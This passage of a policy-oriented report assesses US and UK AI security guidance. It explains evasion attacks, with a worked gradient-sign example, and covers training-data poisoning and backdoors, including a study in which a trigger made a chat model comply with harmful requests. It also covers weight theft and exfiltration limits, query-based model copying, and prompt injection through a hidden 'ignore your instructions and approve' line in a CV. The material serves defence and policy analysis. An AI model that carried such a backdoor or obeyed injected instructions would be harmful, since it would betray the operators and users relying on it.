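For example, one outcome in NIST's draft is that organisations identify improvements from security tests and exercises. In the column on securing AI, NIST writes that standard practices apply and gives the outcome foundational priority. But in the column of general considerations, it tells organisations to draw improvements from AI red teaming, in which testers attack an AI system to find out how it can be made to misbehave. An experienced network tester may never have done this. AI red teaming is closely related to adversarial testing, which was one of only two AI-only measures in the April 2024 guide.

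The outcome on binding identities to credentials has the same problem. A reader who looked only at the column on securing AI would learn that standard practices apply, but would miss the authors' warning in the general column that a language model or agent may have access to data and tools that its user lacks. This can allow a "confused deputy" attack, in which someone tricks a privileged program into using its privileges on their behalf.

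Better layout could solve part of this, and NIST asked reviewers whether it should present the three subjects separately. A deeper problem is that the framework's headings predate the AI additions, so NIST has to fit every AI-specific measure under an outcome written for IT in general. A machine learning specialist may not think to look there, and a security specialist may not notice anything unfamiliar.

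### What separation can leave out

Supporters of this view reply that a separate AI discipline can leave AI systems outside normal security. Suppose a company makes its data scientists responsible for AI security and its security department responsible for everything else. The data scientists may test the model thoroughly against hostile inputs while nobody patches the server it runs on. The security department may leave the model's account out of its reviews, and an alert at night may reach no one. A thief with a stolen password could then copy the company's most valuable model more easily than its payroll records.

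A specialist AI security team would also need to know which systems contain AI in order to protect them. Megas and colleagues note that AI is increasingly embedded in existing systems and that an organisation may struggle to identify it, especially in products it has bought. The security department at least has an inventory of the organisation's software, including products whose suppliers later add a language model.

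Both failures are plausible, and it would take incident records to show which one attackers exploit more often. But a company doesn't have to accept one to avoid the other, because the reply is about who is responsible and the objection is about what their instructions contain. One department can be responsible for all systems and still work from a framework that clearly marks what AI changes. This is the best version of the agencies' position, but it depends on such a framework being available.

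So far the US has only drafts. NIST took comments on the profile until 30 January 2026 and held three online working sessions in April and May. NIST's project page, now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, gives the status as "Reviewing Comments" and lists no later draft. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) says that participants at a January workshop raised the profile's stability over time, the need for consistent AI terms and ideas for more specific guidance.

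A companion project, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, is meant to be more practical. An overlay selects controls from NIST's large catalogue, SP 800-53, and adapts them to a particular use. The project has five planned uses: language-model assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development. NIST had aimed to issue the first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. By 20 October 2026, after that year had ended, the project page offered a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive models, but no public draft overlay.

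In May 2026 the agencies told organisations to manage agents within existing frameworks, while NIST was still working out what to change in its own frameworks for AI. Until NIST finishes, a security team that follows the agencies' advice has to get AI-specific guidance from other sources, including the joint guidance itself. The shortage of AI-only measures in the April 2024 guide is therefore a more serious weakness than it would be if the general frameworks already contained them.

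## The view that AI systems have flaws of their own

The joint guidance has included a case for AI-specific measures from the start. In a short section of the 2023 guidelines headed "Why is AI security different?", UK NCSC and its partners say that AI systems face "new types of vulnerabilities" as well as existing threats. They use the term "adversarial machine learning" for attacks that exploit fundamental vulnerabilities in machine learning components. Such attacks can make a model classify or predict badly, let users take unauthorized actions, or extract sensitive information about the model.

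The agencies do not explain what makes these vulnerabilities fundamental. Their definition is also broad, because the components it covers include hardware, software and supply chains, which conventional attackers also target. The current final edition of NIST's taxonomy (Hamin and five co-authors, March 2025) covers only attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning, and leaves attacks on the surrounding platform to ordinary cyber security. The strongest version of the view concerns this narrower group of attacks. It holds that learning itself creates weaknesses that nobody can patch like a bug.

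### Flaws without a patch

A report from Harvard's Belfer Center puts this view most bluntly, arguing that attacks on AI exploit something inherent in the algorithms and that existing cyber security and policy tools cannot solve the problem. Researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University centre for technology and security policy, write more cautiously that patches for machine learning flaws often fix only part of the problem and are expensive or significantly reduce performance, so vendors may be unable or unwilling to apply them.

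A trained model contains no written rules, so a programmer has no faulty line of code to correct. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that standard training does not optimize for resistance to hostile inputs. A model that fails on them may therefore still have met its training objective.

Goodfellow and his co-authors also gave a reason to doubt that these flaws are "inherent". A large enough neural network can in principle represent a function that resists such inputs, but it is hard to find a training procedure that produces one. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) notes that researchers have studied hostile images for over a decade with little improvement in robustness, whereas small code changes fix many conventional flaws. It concedes that some conventional flaws are also long-lived and unpatchable, so the difference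 is one of degree.

AI companies make a similar argument, but they benefit from it because a company is held less responsible for a flaw it calls unfixable. The record of failed defences is therefore better evidence than the companies' word. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) quotes OpenAI's reason for excluding model security issues from its bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report flaws. OpenAI says these issues are not standalone vulnerabilities that it can fix directly. The paper compares this with the software industry's old habit of shipping a product first and securing it in a later version.

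### How tiny changes flip a decision

NIST uses the term "evasion attack" for feeding adversarial inputs to a finished model. The attacker starts with an input that the model classifies correctly and alters it, often too slightly for a person to notice, until the model gives a different answer.

A linear model, the simplest kind, shows how this can happen. Suppose one sorts greyscale photographs of road signs into "stop" and "speed limit". A photograph of 100 by 100 pixels reaches the model as 10,000 numbers, each between 0 for black and 1 for white. The model multiplies each pixel x by a weight w, adds up the results and adds a constant b:

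score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀₀ + b

A positive score means "stop" and a negative one means "speed limit". Suppose that every weight is either +0.02 or −0.02, and that a photograph of a stop sign scores +1.5. The attacker wants a negative score but will change no pixel by more than 0.01, which is about two and a half of the 255 steps between black and white in an ordinary digital image. If no pixel is already at the end of its range, the attack goes as follows:

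1. Darken every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01.
2. Brighten every pixel that has a negative weight by 0.01.
3. Each of these changes lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002.
4. Together, the 10,000 changes lower it by 2.
5. The new score is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, and the model answers "speed limit".

Goodfellow and colleagues give the general rule that the score moves by εmn, where ε is the largest change allowed to any one input, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. The total effect grows with the number of pixels, even though the limit on each pixel stays the same. On an image of 10 by 10 pixels with weights of the same size, the attack would move the score by only 0.02 and the answer would not change.

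Random noise does far less damage. If a tester tossed a coin for each of the 10,000 pixels to decide whether to brighten or darken it by 0.01, most of the effects would cancel out, and the score would typically move by about 0.02 instead of 2. So a tester could try random noise for years without finding the failure that an attacker finds in one step.

A modern image model has many layers of weights, so the attacker can't simply read off one weight for each pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues' solution, the fast gradient sign method, is to calculate the change η from this formula:

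η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's answer is, given its weights θ, the input x and the correct answer y. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows, for each pixel, whether brightening it would raise or lower the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction, and ε sets the size of the step. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to raise the loss, using the same kind of calculation that developers use in training to change the weights and lower it.

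Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. A neural network that read all ten digits got 89.4% of the altered images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. These tests used a large ε of 0.25, which visibly alters the images but leaves the digits readable to people. For one photograph, an ε of 0.007 was enough to change the answer of GoogLeNet, a leading image model of the time.

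The paper concluded that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later tested this explanation and found evidence against it. The original and altered images lay in different linear regions of the network, and the network's behaviour was less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The arithmetic above is therefore exact for linear models but only a rough guide to deep ones. The attack works on both, and engineers are trying to remove the weakness while its cause is still disputed.

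Computing the gradient directly requires the model's weights, so ordinary access controls on the weights block the attacker's easiest method. But according to Hamin and colleagues, recent methods can fool a classifier without the weights by sending it queries, typically fewer than 1,000, and studying the answers. An attacker can also train a substitute model, build adversarial inputs for it, and use them on the real target, because the same input often fools both.

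### Monitoring and adversarial training

To counter such inputs, UK NCSC and its partners advise providers to monitor and log what users send to a system. They add that this "could include" explicit detection of adversarial inputs or of out-of-distribution inputs, meaning ones unlike the training data. Detection is hard because the changes can be very small. Those made to the stop sign, for example, are smaller than the ones many cameras would introduce by accident.

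Theoretical results support this pessimism about detection. Hamin and colleagues cite a proof that detecting adversarial inputs is as hard as building a model that classifies them correctly. Another result shows that detecting out-of-distribution inputs can be impossible where they overlap with normal ones. In practice, researchers have bypassed ten published detection methods. Logging, the other half of the advice, is ordinary security practice and remains useful despite these problems. A log can show that one account has sent hundreds of nearly identical images, and it gives investigators the inputs they need after a failure.

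The 2023 guidelines also list adversarial training as a consideration in choosing a model. In Goodfellow and colleagues' version, the developer generates new adversarial inputs throughout training and weights them equally with the clean examples. This cut their digit-reading network's error rate on adversarial inputs from 89.4% to 17.9%, but its average confidence in the remaining errors was 81.4%.

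Developers have strengthened the method since then, and NIST's taxonomy lists it among the three most promising defences. But it is expensive, usually makes a model less accurate on normal inputs, and protects best against the kinds of attack that the developer used in training. Hamin and colleagues report that researchers repeatedly publish defences that stronger attacks then defeat, including thirteen in a single study. In practice, then, the claim that nobody can patch these flaws means that developers can lower the failure rate but can't eliminate the flaws.

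The other two defences on NIST's list come closer to a guarantee. In randomised smoothing, the system adds random noise to many copies of an input and returns the most common answer, which provably stays the same for changes to the input below a certain size. In formal verification, engineers prove mathematically that no small change to a given input can alter the answer. Smoothing reduces accuracy and covers only some inputs, and verification is too slow for large models. The agencies mention neither method in the 2023 guidelines, although a developer of a small, safety-critical model might find them more useful than general advice on hardening.

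### Data poisoning and backdoors

Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. Hamin and colleagues classify poisoning attacks by their effect. An availability attack makes the model worse at everything, and a targeted attack changes its answers on a few chosen inputs. A backdoor makes the model misbehave only when the input contains a particular trigger.

The first backdoor attack of this kind, BadNets, dates from 2017. It added a small patch to some of the training images and changed their labels to one the attacker had chosen. The model learned to give that label to any image with the patch. The training code worked correctly throughout, storing this pattern in the weights as it does every useful pattern. The taxonomy reports a theoretical result to the same effect: without further assumptions about the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature of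 the data.

How serious the threat is depends heavily on how much data an attacker must control. Earlier studies assumed a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which is an impractical amount of text for a model trained on a large part of the web. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025).

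They trained language models from scratch in four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Each size normally got about 20 tokens (word fragments) of text per weight, and the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset. With some variations in the amount of clean text and three repetitions of every set-up, they trained 72 models in total.

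Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The models were supposed to learn to produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers compared the perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, of each model's output with and without the trigger. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, and the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, yet the attack worked about equally well on both.

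Two further experiments showed the same pattern. In one, the trigger made a partly trained model switch from English to German. In the other, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a finished chat model (trained it further on a smaller dataset) to comply with harmful requests that included the trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

The study undermines the idea that large models are safe because a few bad documents are lost among many good ones, but it doesn't show that 250 web pages can take over a commercial chatbot. The researchers did not test whether backdoors from early training would survive the safety training that developers add later, and they describe earlier findings on that as inconclusive. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the English-to-German backdoor. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a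 backdoor that made an agent take a specific harmful action might need more documents. The researchers also didn't have to get their documents past a developer's filters.

### What a hash can prove

The agencies address poisoning most fully in NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025). DWT's remark that the guide's practices are not specific to AI fits its ten general recommendations, which include encryption and secure deletion. The rest of the guide is more specialised and describes particular ways an attacker can get bad data into a training set.

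One of these is split-view poisoning. Some large image datasets are lists of web addresses, and the developer downloads the images later. In the meantime some of the domains expire, and anyone can buy them and replace the images. According to NSA and its partners, controlling enough of a dataset to poison it effectively often costs about $1,000, and as little as $60 for the COYO-700M dataset.

Cryptographic hashing, an ordinary security control, works well here. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. The dataset's curator publishes a hash of every image, and the developer discards any download that doesn't match. This stops the attacker who bought the domain, without anyone needing to know what a poisoned image looks like.

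In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker acts before the hash exists. Wikipedia publishes a copy of its text twice a month, at known times. An attacker can insert malicious edits just before the copy is made, leaving volunteers too little time to remove them. The guide cites an analysis that estimated an attacker could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. A hash or digital signature would then certify the poisoned copy. The table shows where these controls help, using the cases in the guide.

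| When the bad data enters | Would a hash or signature catch it? | Other advice in the guide |
|---|---|---|
| After a curator has listed the web page | Yes, if the curator hashed the clean original | Curators should recheck pages periodically |
| Just before a scheduled copy | No, because the copy already contains it | Copy pages in random order; freeze edits until somebody reviews them |
| Before a web crawler visits the page | No, because there is no trusted earlier version | Trust only data that many sites repeat, or avoid crawled data |
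| After the developer has stored the data | Yes | Keep a signed record of changes; stop training if the check fails |

The agencies admit that their remedies for frontrunning depend on curators recognising malicious edits, and that subtle edits may look valid to a person. They call judgements about which domains to trust for crawled data "ad-hoc and insufficient". The April 2024 guide's advice to keep a catalogue of trusted data sources therefore suits a hospital training on its own records better than a company training on the web. The agencies also say that it is not yet practical to prescribe a precise method for filtering web-scale data, and describe filtering as "a best-effort endeavor".

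The agencies recommend that buyers ask suppliers for a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free of known compromised data. Because the certificate covers only known problems, a supplier who has never looked for a backdoor can sign it honestly. It gives the buyer someone to hold responsible, as supply chain rules often do, but it is weak evidence about what the model has learned.

### Advice on detecting and diluting poison

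Some of the guide's technical advice looks weaker in light of later research. NSA and its partners suggest countering inaccurate information in training data by adding more clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples so that the model "forgets" them. Five months later, Souly and colleagues found that more than twenty times as much clean data did not protect their larger models.

The two do not directly conflict. The agencies were writing about false or misleading information, which clean documents may contradict. A backdoor trigger is usually a phrase that appears nowhere else, so the model learns nothing about it from clean documents. The agencies also limited their advice to cases with few poisoned examples, but 250 documents is few, and dilution is the wrong defense against backdoors. Training on clean data after the poisoned data is better supported, but even that weakened one backdoor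 only gradually.

The guide also recommends anomaly detection, which removes statistically unusual examples before training. This would probably catch documents full of random tokens, but Hamin and colleagues report that cleaning methods work best when a relatively large share of the data is poisoned, and less well against stealthy attacks.

The agencies also suggest combining several distinct models and accepting their majority answer, since the poisoned data may have affected only some of them. This reasoning holds if the models learned from different data. NIST's taxonomy describes versions of this defence in which the developer splits the training data into separate parts and trains one model on each, which limits how many models a given number of poisoned examples can affect. The agencies leave out this step, and without it every model could learn the same backdoor.

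The agencies advise operators to treat a gradual decline in a model's performance as a sign of drift and an abrupt one as a sign of an attack. This test can reveal an availability attack, which lowers accuracy generally, but it works poorly for backdoors. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuned models behaved normally when the trigger was absent, so an operator watching average accuracy would have seen no change.

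Monitoring user feedback may be more useful. Hamin and colleagues note that the documented real-world poisoning cases involved systems that kept learning after release, such as Gmail's spam filter. Attackers sent it millions of emails to try to retrain it. A company that controls when and from whom its model learns can prevent many such attacks with ordinary access rules and review.

### Where the three views part

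The critics, the agencies and the researchers who stress AI's own flaws agree that an AI system needs patches, passwords and backups. They disagree about how well these controls protect the model itself. The hash example suggests that the answer depends on the attack, since hashes stop split-view poisoning but not frontrunning. Experts were also divided in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 of them. One participant wrote that the vulnerability lies in the AI system and not in the model. Another considered the architecture inherently flawed because a model processes administrators' and users' prompts identically, but concluded that only safeguards outside the model could reduce the risk. People can therefore recommend similar defences even when they disagree about the source of a flaw.

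They also disagree about which flaws attackers will use. The security writer Bruce Schneier accepts that models bring new risks, but argues in *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (Schneier on Security) that attackers will get in through the conventional software, computers and networks around them. Even attackers who target the model may not need gradients. Hamin and colleagues report that researchers examined 100 adversarial images that had reached a commercial phishing detector and found simple tricks such as cropping and blurring. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) describes how a conventional flaw can give an attacker the access needed to poison a model, and how a flaw in the model can make a conventional breach worse, so a strict division between the two kinds of flaw looks artificial. If Schneier is right about which flaws attackers will use most often, guidance that consists mostly of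 ordinary controls may reflect the threat accurately.

AI agents could change how much of the guidance is specific to AI, because a manipulated model can then take actions as well as produce text. The agencies see this as a reason to apply existing principles more strictly. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) sharply distinguishes infrastructure faults, such as a server without a login, from manipulation through the meaning of text, such as hidden instructions in a tool's description. The paper argues that the two even require different evidence to establish that a vulnerability exists. A scanner can confirm that a login is missing, but one successful manipulation of an agent doesn't show how often it would work or which other wordings would succeed.

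Finally, the guidance varies in how easily developers can act on it. A hash check is an exact procedure, but the suggestion that monitoring "could include" detecting adversarial inputs comes without a method, a threshold or a way to tell whether the detection works. Critics can fairly call that vague, and the agencies can fairly reply that researchers have no reliable method for them to prescribe, as they openly said about filtering web data. Until there is one, a security team deploying a model has to decide how much to let it do.

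## Protecting model weights

Advice on protecting model weights is specific to AI if weights change what a security team has to do, even when the advice is worded like older security guidance. If the team can protect weights exactly as it protects other valuable files, the critics are right about this part of the guidance.

In the April 2024 guide, NSA and its partners advise operators to:

- limit access to the weights to a few privileged users under two-person control;
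- encrypt stored weights and keep the keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys internally without releasing them;
- isolate the storage, for example in a vault, in a separate restricted network zone or "using an HSM";
- add hardware protections "as feasible", such as disabling unneeded communication hardware and guarding against electrical or radio emissions that leak data;
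- make interfaces return only the data that a task needs.

A bank that guards cryptographic keys would recognise every item. The guide doesn't rank the measures or explain which attackers each one would stop.

### How weights differ from passwords and databases

Model weights can't be stored only as a hash, the way a website can store passwords, because the operator needs the actual numbers to run the model. They also can't be changed easily after a theft, as a password can, because the operator would have to train the model again. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. It puts the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, so a thief avoids nearly all the expense.

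A database can stay mostly encrypted while a program fetches a few records, but a language model needs its weights for every token it produces. Some designs use only a small share of the weights at a time, but they use different weights from token to token, so in practice all the weights sit unencrypted in processor memory for as long as the service runs. Encrypting stored weights protects them from someone who steals a disk or a backup, but not from an intruder who controls the running server.

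Confidential computing is meant to protect weights while they are in use. The processor decrypts data only inside a sealed area that even the machine's administrator can't read. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, although it wasn't ready for production in mid-2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a non-profit task force that works with AI companies, describes gaps that remained in March 2026: memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on a separate processor, and the commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. The April 2024 guide recommends encrypting weights in storage and data in transit, but has no advice on encrypting weights in use.

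### Limits on outgoing data

The size of the weights helps the defender. RAND assumed in 2024 that the most advanced models took up terabytes. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so over a connection that carries 100 megabits a second, copying it takes

8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours.

Stolen weights would take most of a day to cross the same connection, while a stolen password would take a tiny fraction of a second. This gives the defender time to notice the theft, and restricting how much data may leave can extend that time to years. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. Such a cap works even if no one detects the attack.

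RAND suggests several caps on outgoing data. One example lets 400 kilobytes an hour leave a server where researchers run their own code with the weights. A stricter cap uses hardware to limit all data leaving a protected installation to, for example, 5% of the weights' size per year. RAND also advises defenders to assume that the weights are effectively at most a tenth the size of their files, since a thief might copy them at lower precision or take only part of the model. The table applies these figures to a one-terabyte model.

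| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy everything | Time if a tenth is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 5% of the weights a year | 20 years | 2 years |
| 400 kilobytes an hour | 285 years | 29 years |

Even a tenfold allowance for compression may be too small. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found that a thief willing to repair the model afterwards could shrink the weights at least sixteenfold with little loss of quality. Their main experiment used a small model, but they found signs that larger models compress better.

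Caps also restrict legitimate use, and RAND reports a "heated debate" among its experts about whether they are workable. Some thought caps would barely affect users, while others called them both ineffective and severely harmful to normal service. They could disagree because the effect of a cap depends on how many people use the model. For a one-terabyte model, a cap of 5% a year allows 50 gigabytes, or about 137 megabytes a day. Brown and colleagues assume an average text user receives ten pages a day, or roughly 30 kilobytes. One installation could then serve about 4,600 people, which is far too few for a popular chatbot but plenty for a research team.

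Limits on outgoing data need care even for research teams. RAND suggests at one point a monthly quota of one gigabyte for each of perhaps 50 researcher accounts. Together, those accounts could send out 600 gigabytes a year, more than half of a one-terabyte model, although RAND's example of a safe total is under 1% of the model a year.

Compression can help the defender too, because text usually compresses much better than weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests letting the most capable model send only very short answers to a weaker model, which writes the full reply outside the protected area. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), Anthropic already limits outgoing data.

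The April 2024 guide doesn't mention a cap. It recommends firewalls with lists of permitted connections, which control where data can go but not how much. The omission is significant because a cap is the clearest example of an old control that has to change for a new kind of asset. Companies have long tried to stop data leaving their networks, but a strict limit on volume would do little to protect a password file or a small customer database. It works for weights because they are much larger than the outputs people need. Smaller models benefit less. A model with 8 billion weights, at two bytes each, would cross the 100-megabit connection in about 21 minutes.

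### Can an HSM hold a model?

An HSM is a practical and common place to keep the encryption keys, but not the weights themselves. A typical encryption key has 256 bits, and a one-terabyte model is about 31 billion times larger. An ordinary HSM also can't run a large language model, so the weights would have to leave it to be used on other processors, where it would no longer protect them.

RAND's interviewees included eight senior security staff from leading AI companies. Its report recommends developing devices similar to hardware security modules that could run and fine-tune a model without releasing its weights. RAND knew of no existing implementation, and the report lists basic open questions, such as how to synchronise weights across many processors and how to stop an attacker working them out from the results.

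The 2026 draft instead puts the keys in a secure component on each AI chip, and the chip decrypts the weights internally. The draft's acknowledgements name OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, without implying that they endorse all of it. The phrase "using an HSM" in the April 2024 guide makes sense if it means encrypting the weights and storing the keys in the module. An operator of a large model who took it literally would look for a product that RAND couldn't find.

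### RAND's security levels

RAND organises its advice by attacker. It lists 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff, and estimates which attackers could use each. It then sets out five cumulative security levels.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures for weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic encryption; a log of who accessed the weights |
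| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights only on servers; keys in a management system |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that make copying hard; approval by several people |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on output; confidential computing |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, or HSM-like devices that run models |

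The April 2024 advice mixes measures from several of these levels. Keeping keys in a secure device resembles an SL2 measure, two-person control belongs with SL3, and isolated storage and protection against emissions come from SL4 and SL5. Shielding a server room against radio leaks is a poor use of money if researchers keep spare copies of the weights elsewhere. RAND generally advises organisations to get one level working well before investing in the next.

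RAND is also more precise about access. At SL3, it would allow at most 20 people to make copies of the weights and 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network. It explains that interfaces are hard to harden because someone can extract the whole model by repeatedly running even a function that returns only one weight at a time. Many popular tools for debugging models fail the SL3 requirements because they give full access to the weights.

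These numbers are expert judgements, not test results. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the top levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND says its benchmarks are not a standard and that SL5 was impossible to achieve in 2024.

### Weight security in 2026

Since then, industry and research groups have produced the most detailed work on weights. In March 2026, while NIST was still working on its AI overlays for SP 800-53, Thiergart and colleagues published their own, aimed at SL5. They reprint each relevant NIST control word for word and then add what AI requires, so a security team can see what is new.

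In its control on data theft, NIST tells organisations to prevent it and test their defences. The draft adds a physical limit on data leaving a "Weight Enclave", an isolated part of the network in a single building where all work that needs direct access to the weights takes place. Only tested and signed code can run there, and staff can't write and run code interactively. Larger transfers must travel on encrypted physical media. To stay under the limit, the operator can remove a model's intermediate reasoning before sending its answer.

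Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that these rules might make training one model across several sites infeasible. They also say that the limit works only if the model is much larger than the outputs people need, and that private companies may be unable to vet staff well enough without government help. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, with the aim of making SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national effort to reach the same level.

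Practice has sometimes been much further behind. Storing weights on researchers' laptops would fail SL2, but the speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on protecting data centres and weights, says AI developers sometimes still do it.

Securing the weights would also leave other secrets exposed. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the levels to the methods that make models better. These methods are spread across code, documents and people's memories. An employee can give some of them away in a short conversation, which a cap on outgoing data does little to prevent.

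### Copying a model through queries

An attacker may not need access to the files at all. The road-sign model described earlier had 10,000 weights and a constant. If a service returned its exact score, an attacker could copy it as follows:

1. Submit an all-black image, in which every pixel is 0. The score is the constant.
2. Submit an image with one white pixel, whose value is 1. Subtract the constant from the score to get that pixel's weight.
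3. Repeat for the other 9,999 pixels.

After 10,001 queries, the attacker has the whole model. If the service returned only "stop" or "speed limit", the attacker could not do this subtraction, and copying the model would take more work. This is why the advice is to return only what a task needs. The April 2024 guide, however, says the purpose is to inhibit "model inversion", which usually means recovering training data. UK NCSC and its partners had already warned in 2023 that attackers could use queries to reconstruct a model's functionality or its training data.

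Large models are harder to copy exactly. Brown and colleagues cite a 2016 attack that recovered all the weights of a simple classifier and a 2024 attack that recovered only the final layer of a much larger model. Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's answers, is more common. This doesn't reveal the weights, and Brown and colleagues note that the copy usually performs significantly worse, but distillation can still transfer valuable abilities.

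US agencies now treat distillation as a major threat. In a joint advisory on "industrial-scale" distillation, NSA, CISA and the FBI (2026) accuse six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens from American models. Two-person control, encryption and isolated storage can't prevent distillation, because the distiller is a customer who receives ordinary answers.

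The advisory recommends three other measures. AI companies should look for suspicious use, such as a new account that immediately runs at its maximum allowance. They should share what they find with other model and cloud providers. They should also subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the answers less useful as training data. Fraud prevention already involves watching accounts and sharing intelligence, but altering answers in this way is specific to AI. It could also give honest customers worse answers without their knowing that the company suspects them.

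### Who the advice serves

The April 2024 guide contains the agencies' fullest advice on protecting weights, but it is meant for organisations that mostly don't own the weights they hold. Its advice on secrecy therefore best suits a company that runs a supplier's private model on its own servers, where a theft would also harm the supplier. The guide's stated audience doesn't include the laboratories that train the most valuable models. The 2023 guidelines do address these laboratories, but in much less detail, recommending standard security practices and controls on queries.

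A business that only uses a chatbot over the internet has no weights to protect. It can ask how the supplier protects the chatbot's weights, but the guide doesn't suggest any questions.

Many organisations run models whose weights anyone can download. RAND leaves these models out of its report because there is no value in guarding one copy of something public. Two-person control over reading the files would be wasted effort, but control over changing them still matters, since an intruder could swap in weights that contain a backdoor. The UK NCSC and its partners tell developers to publish hashes or signatures of model files as soon as training ends. An operator can use these to check the files after download and whenever the model loads. Secrecy matters again if the operator fine-tunes the model on private records, because the new weights are not public and may reveal some of that data.

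## Prompt injection and the advice to sanitise inputs

In April 2024, NSA and its partners advised operators to validate and sanitise all input data to protect against prompt injection. Web developers have done both for decades. Validation means rejecting input that doesn't have the expected form, such as a date of birth with letters in it. Sanitisation means removing or neutralising the dangerous parts of an input and letting the rest through.

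The UK NCSC co-wrote that guide. On 8 December 2025 it published a blog post by David C, its technical director for platforms research, titled *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. The post doesn't mention the 2024 guide, but it explains why the way web developers think about hostile input fails for language models.

### Why the database fix works

SQL is the language in which programs send commands to databases. Suppose a shop's website looks up orders by surname. The programmer writes most of the command, and the site inserts whatever the visitor types:

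`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = 'Smith'`

The quotation marks mark where the surname begins and ends. A visitor who types a quotation mark can end the surname early, and the database then treats the rest of the text as part of the command. This is called SQL injection, and attackers have used it to copy or change entire databases through one field on a web page.

A programmer could sanitise the input by deleting quotation marks. That stops the simplest attack, but it also mangles the name O'Brien, and the programmer has to think of every other dangerous character. A parameterised query avoids the problem:

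1. The website sends the command with a placeholder, `surname = ?`.
2. The database works out the structure of the command.
3. The website supplies the surname separately.
4. The database compares it with the stored surnames, quotation marks included.

The database fixes the command before it reads the surname, so nothing the visitor types can become a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) sums up the history as "detection lost and structure won". Sanitising was therefore the weaker remedy even for databases. According to David C, SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites.

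### Hidden text in a CV

David C's example is a system for recruiters. The developer writes an instruction for a language model to score whether a CV meets the requirements, and the software adds each candidate's CV below that instruction. One candidate has hidden a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. This is an indirect prompt injection because the candidate has only submitted a document and has no access to the system.

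The model receives the instruction and the CV as one text and predicts the next token from all of it. It never fixes the meaning of the instruction first and then treats the rest as data. A developer can put markers around the CV, but the markers are just more text. Narisetty and colleagues point out that a database can separate commands from data because SQL has a formal grammar, which ordinary language lacks.

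Software could strip out white or microscopic type before the model reads the CV, which would be worth doing. But the candidate could then write the line in plain view, perhaps as a claim that earlier assessors found every requirement met. That claim contains no forbidden characters, and an honest CV might include something similar. David C warns against filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an attack endlessly. Validation still works for narrow fields such as years of experience, where a program can reject anything but a number, but it does little for the free text that people want a language model to read.

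### The argument for a "confusable deputy"

David C's reasoning has four steps:

1. A language model makes no inherent distinction between data and instructions.
2. Detectors, special training and markers all try to add that distinction to a technology that lacks it. It is therefore "very possible" that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection as parameterised queries did SQL injection.
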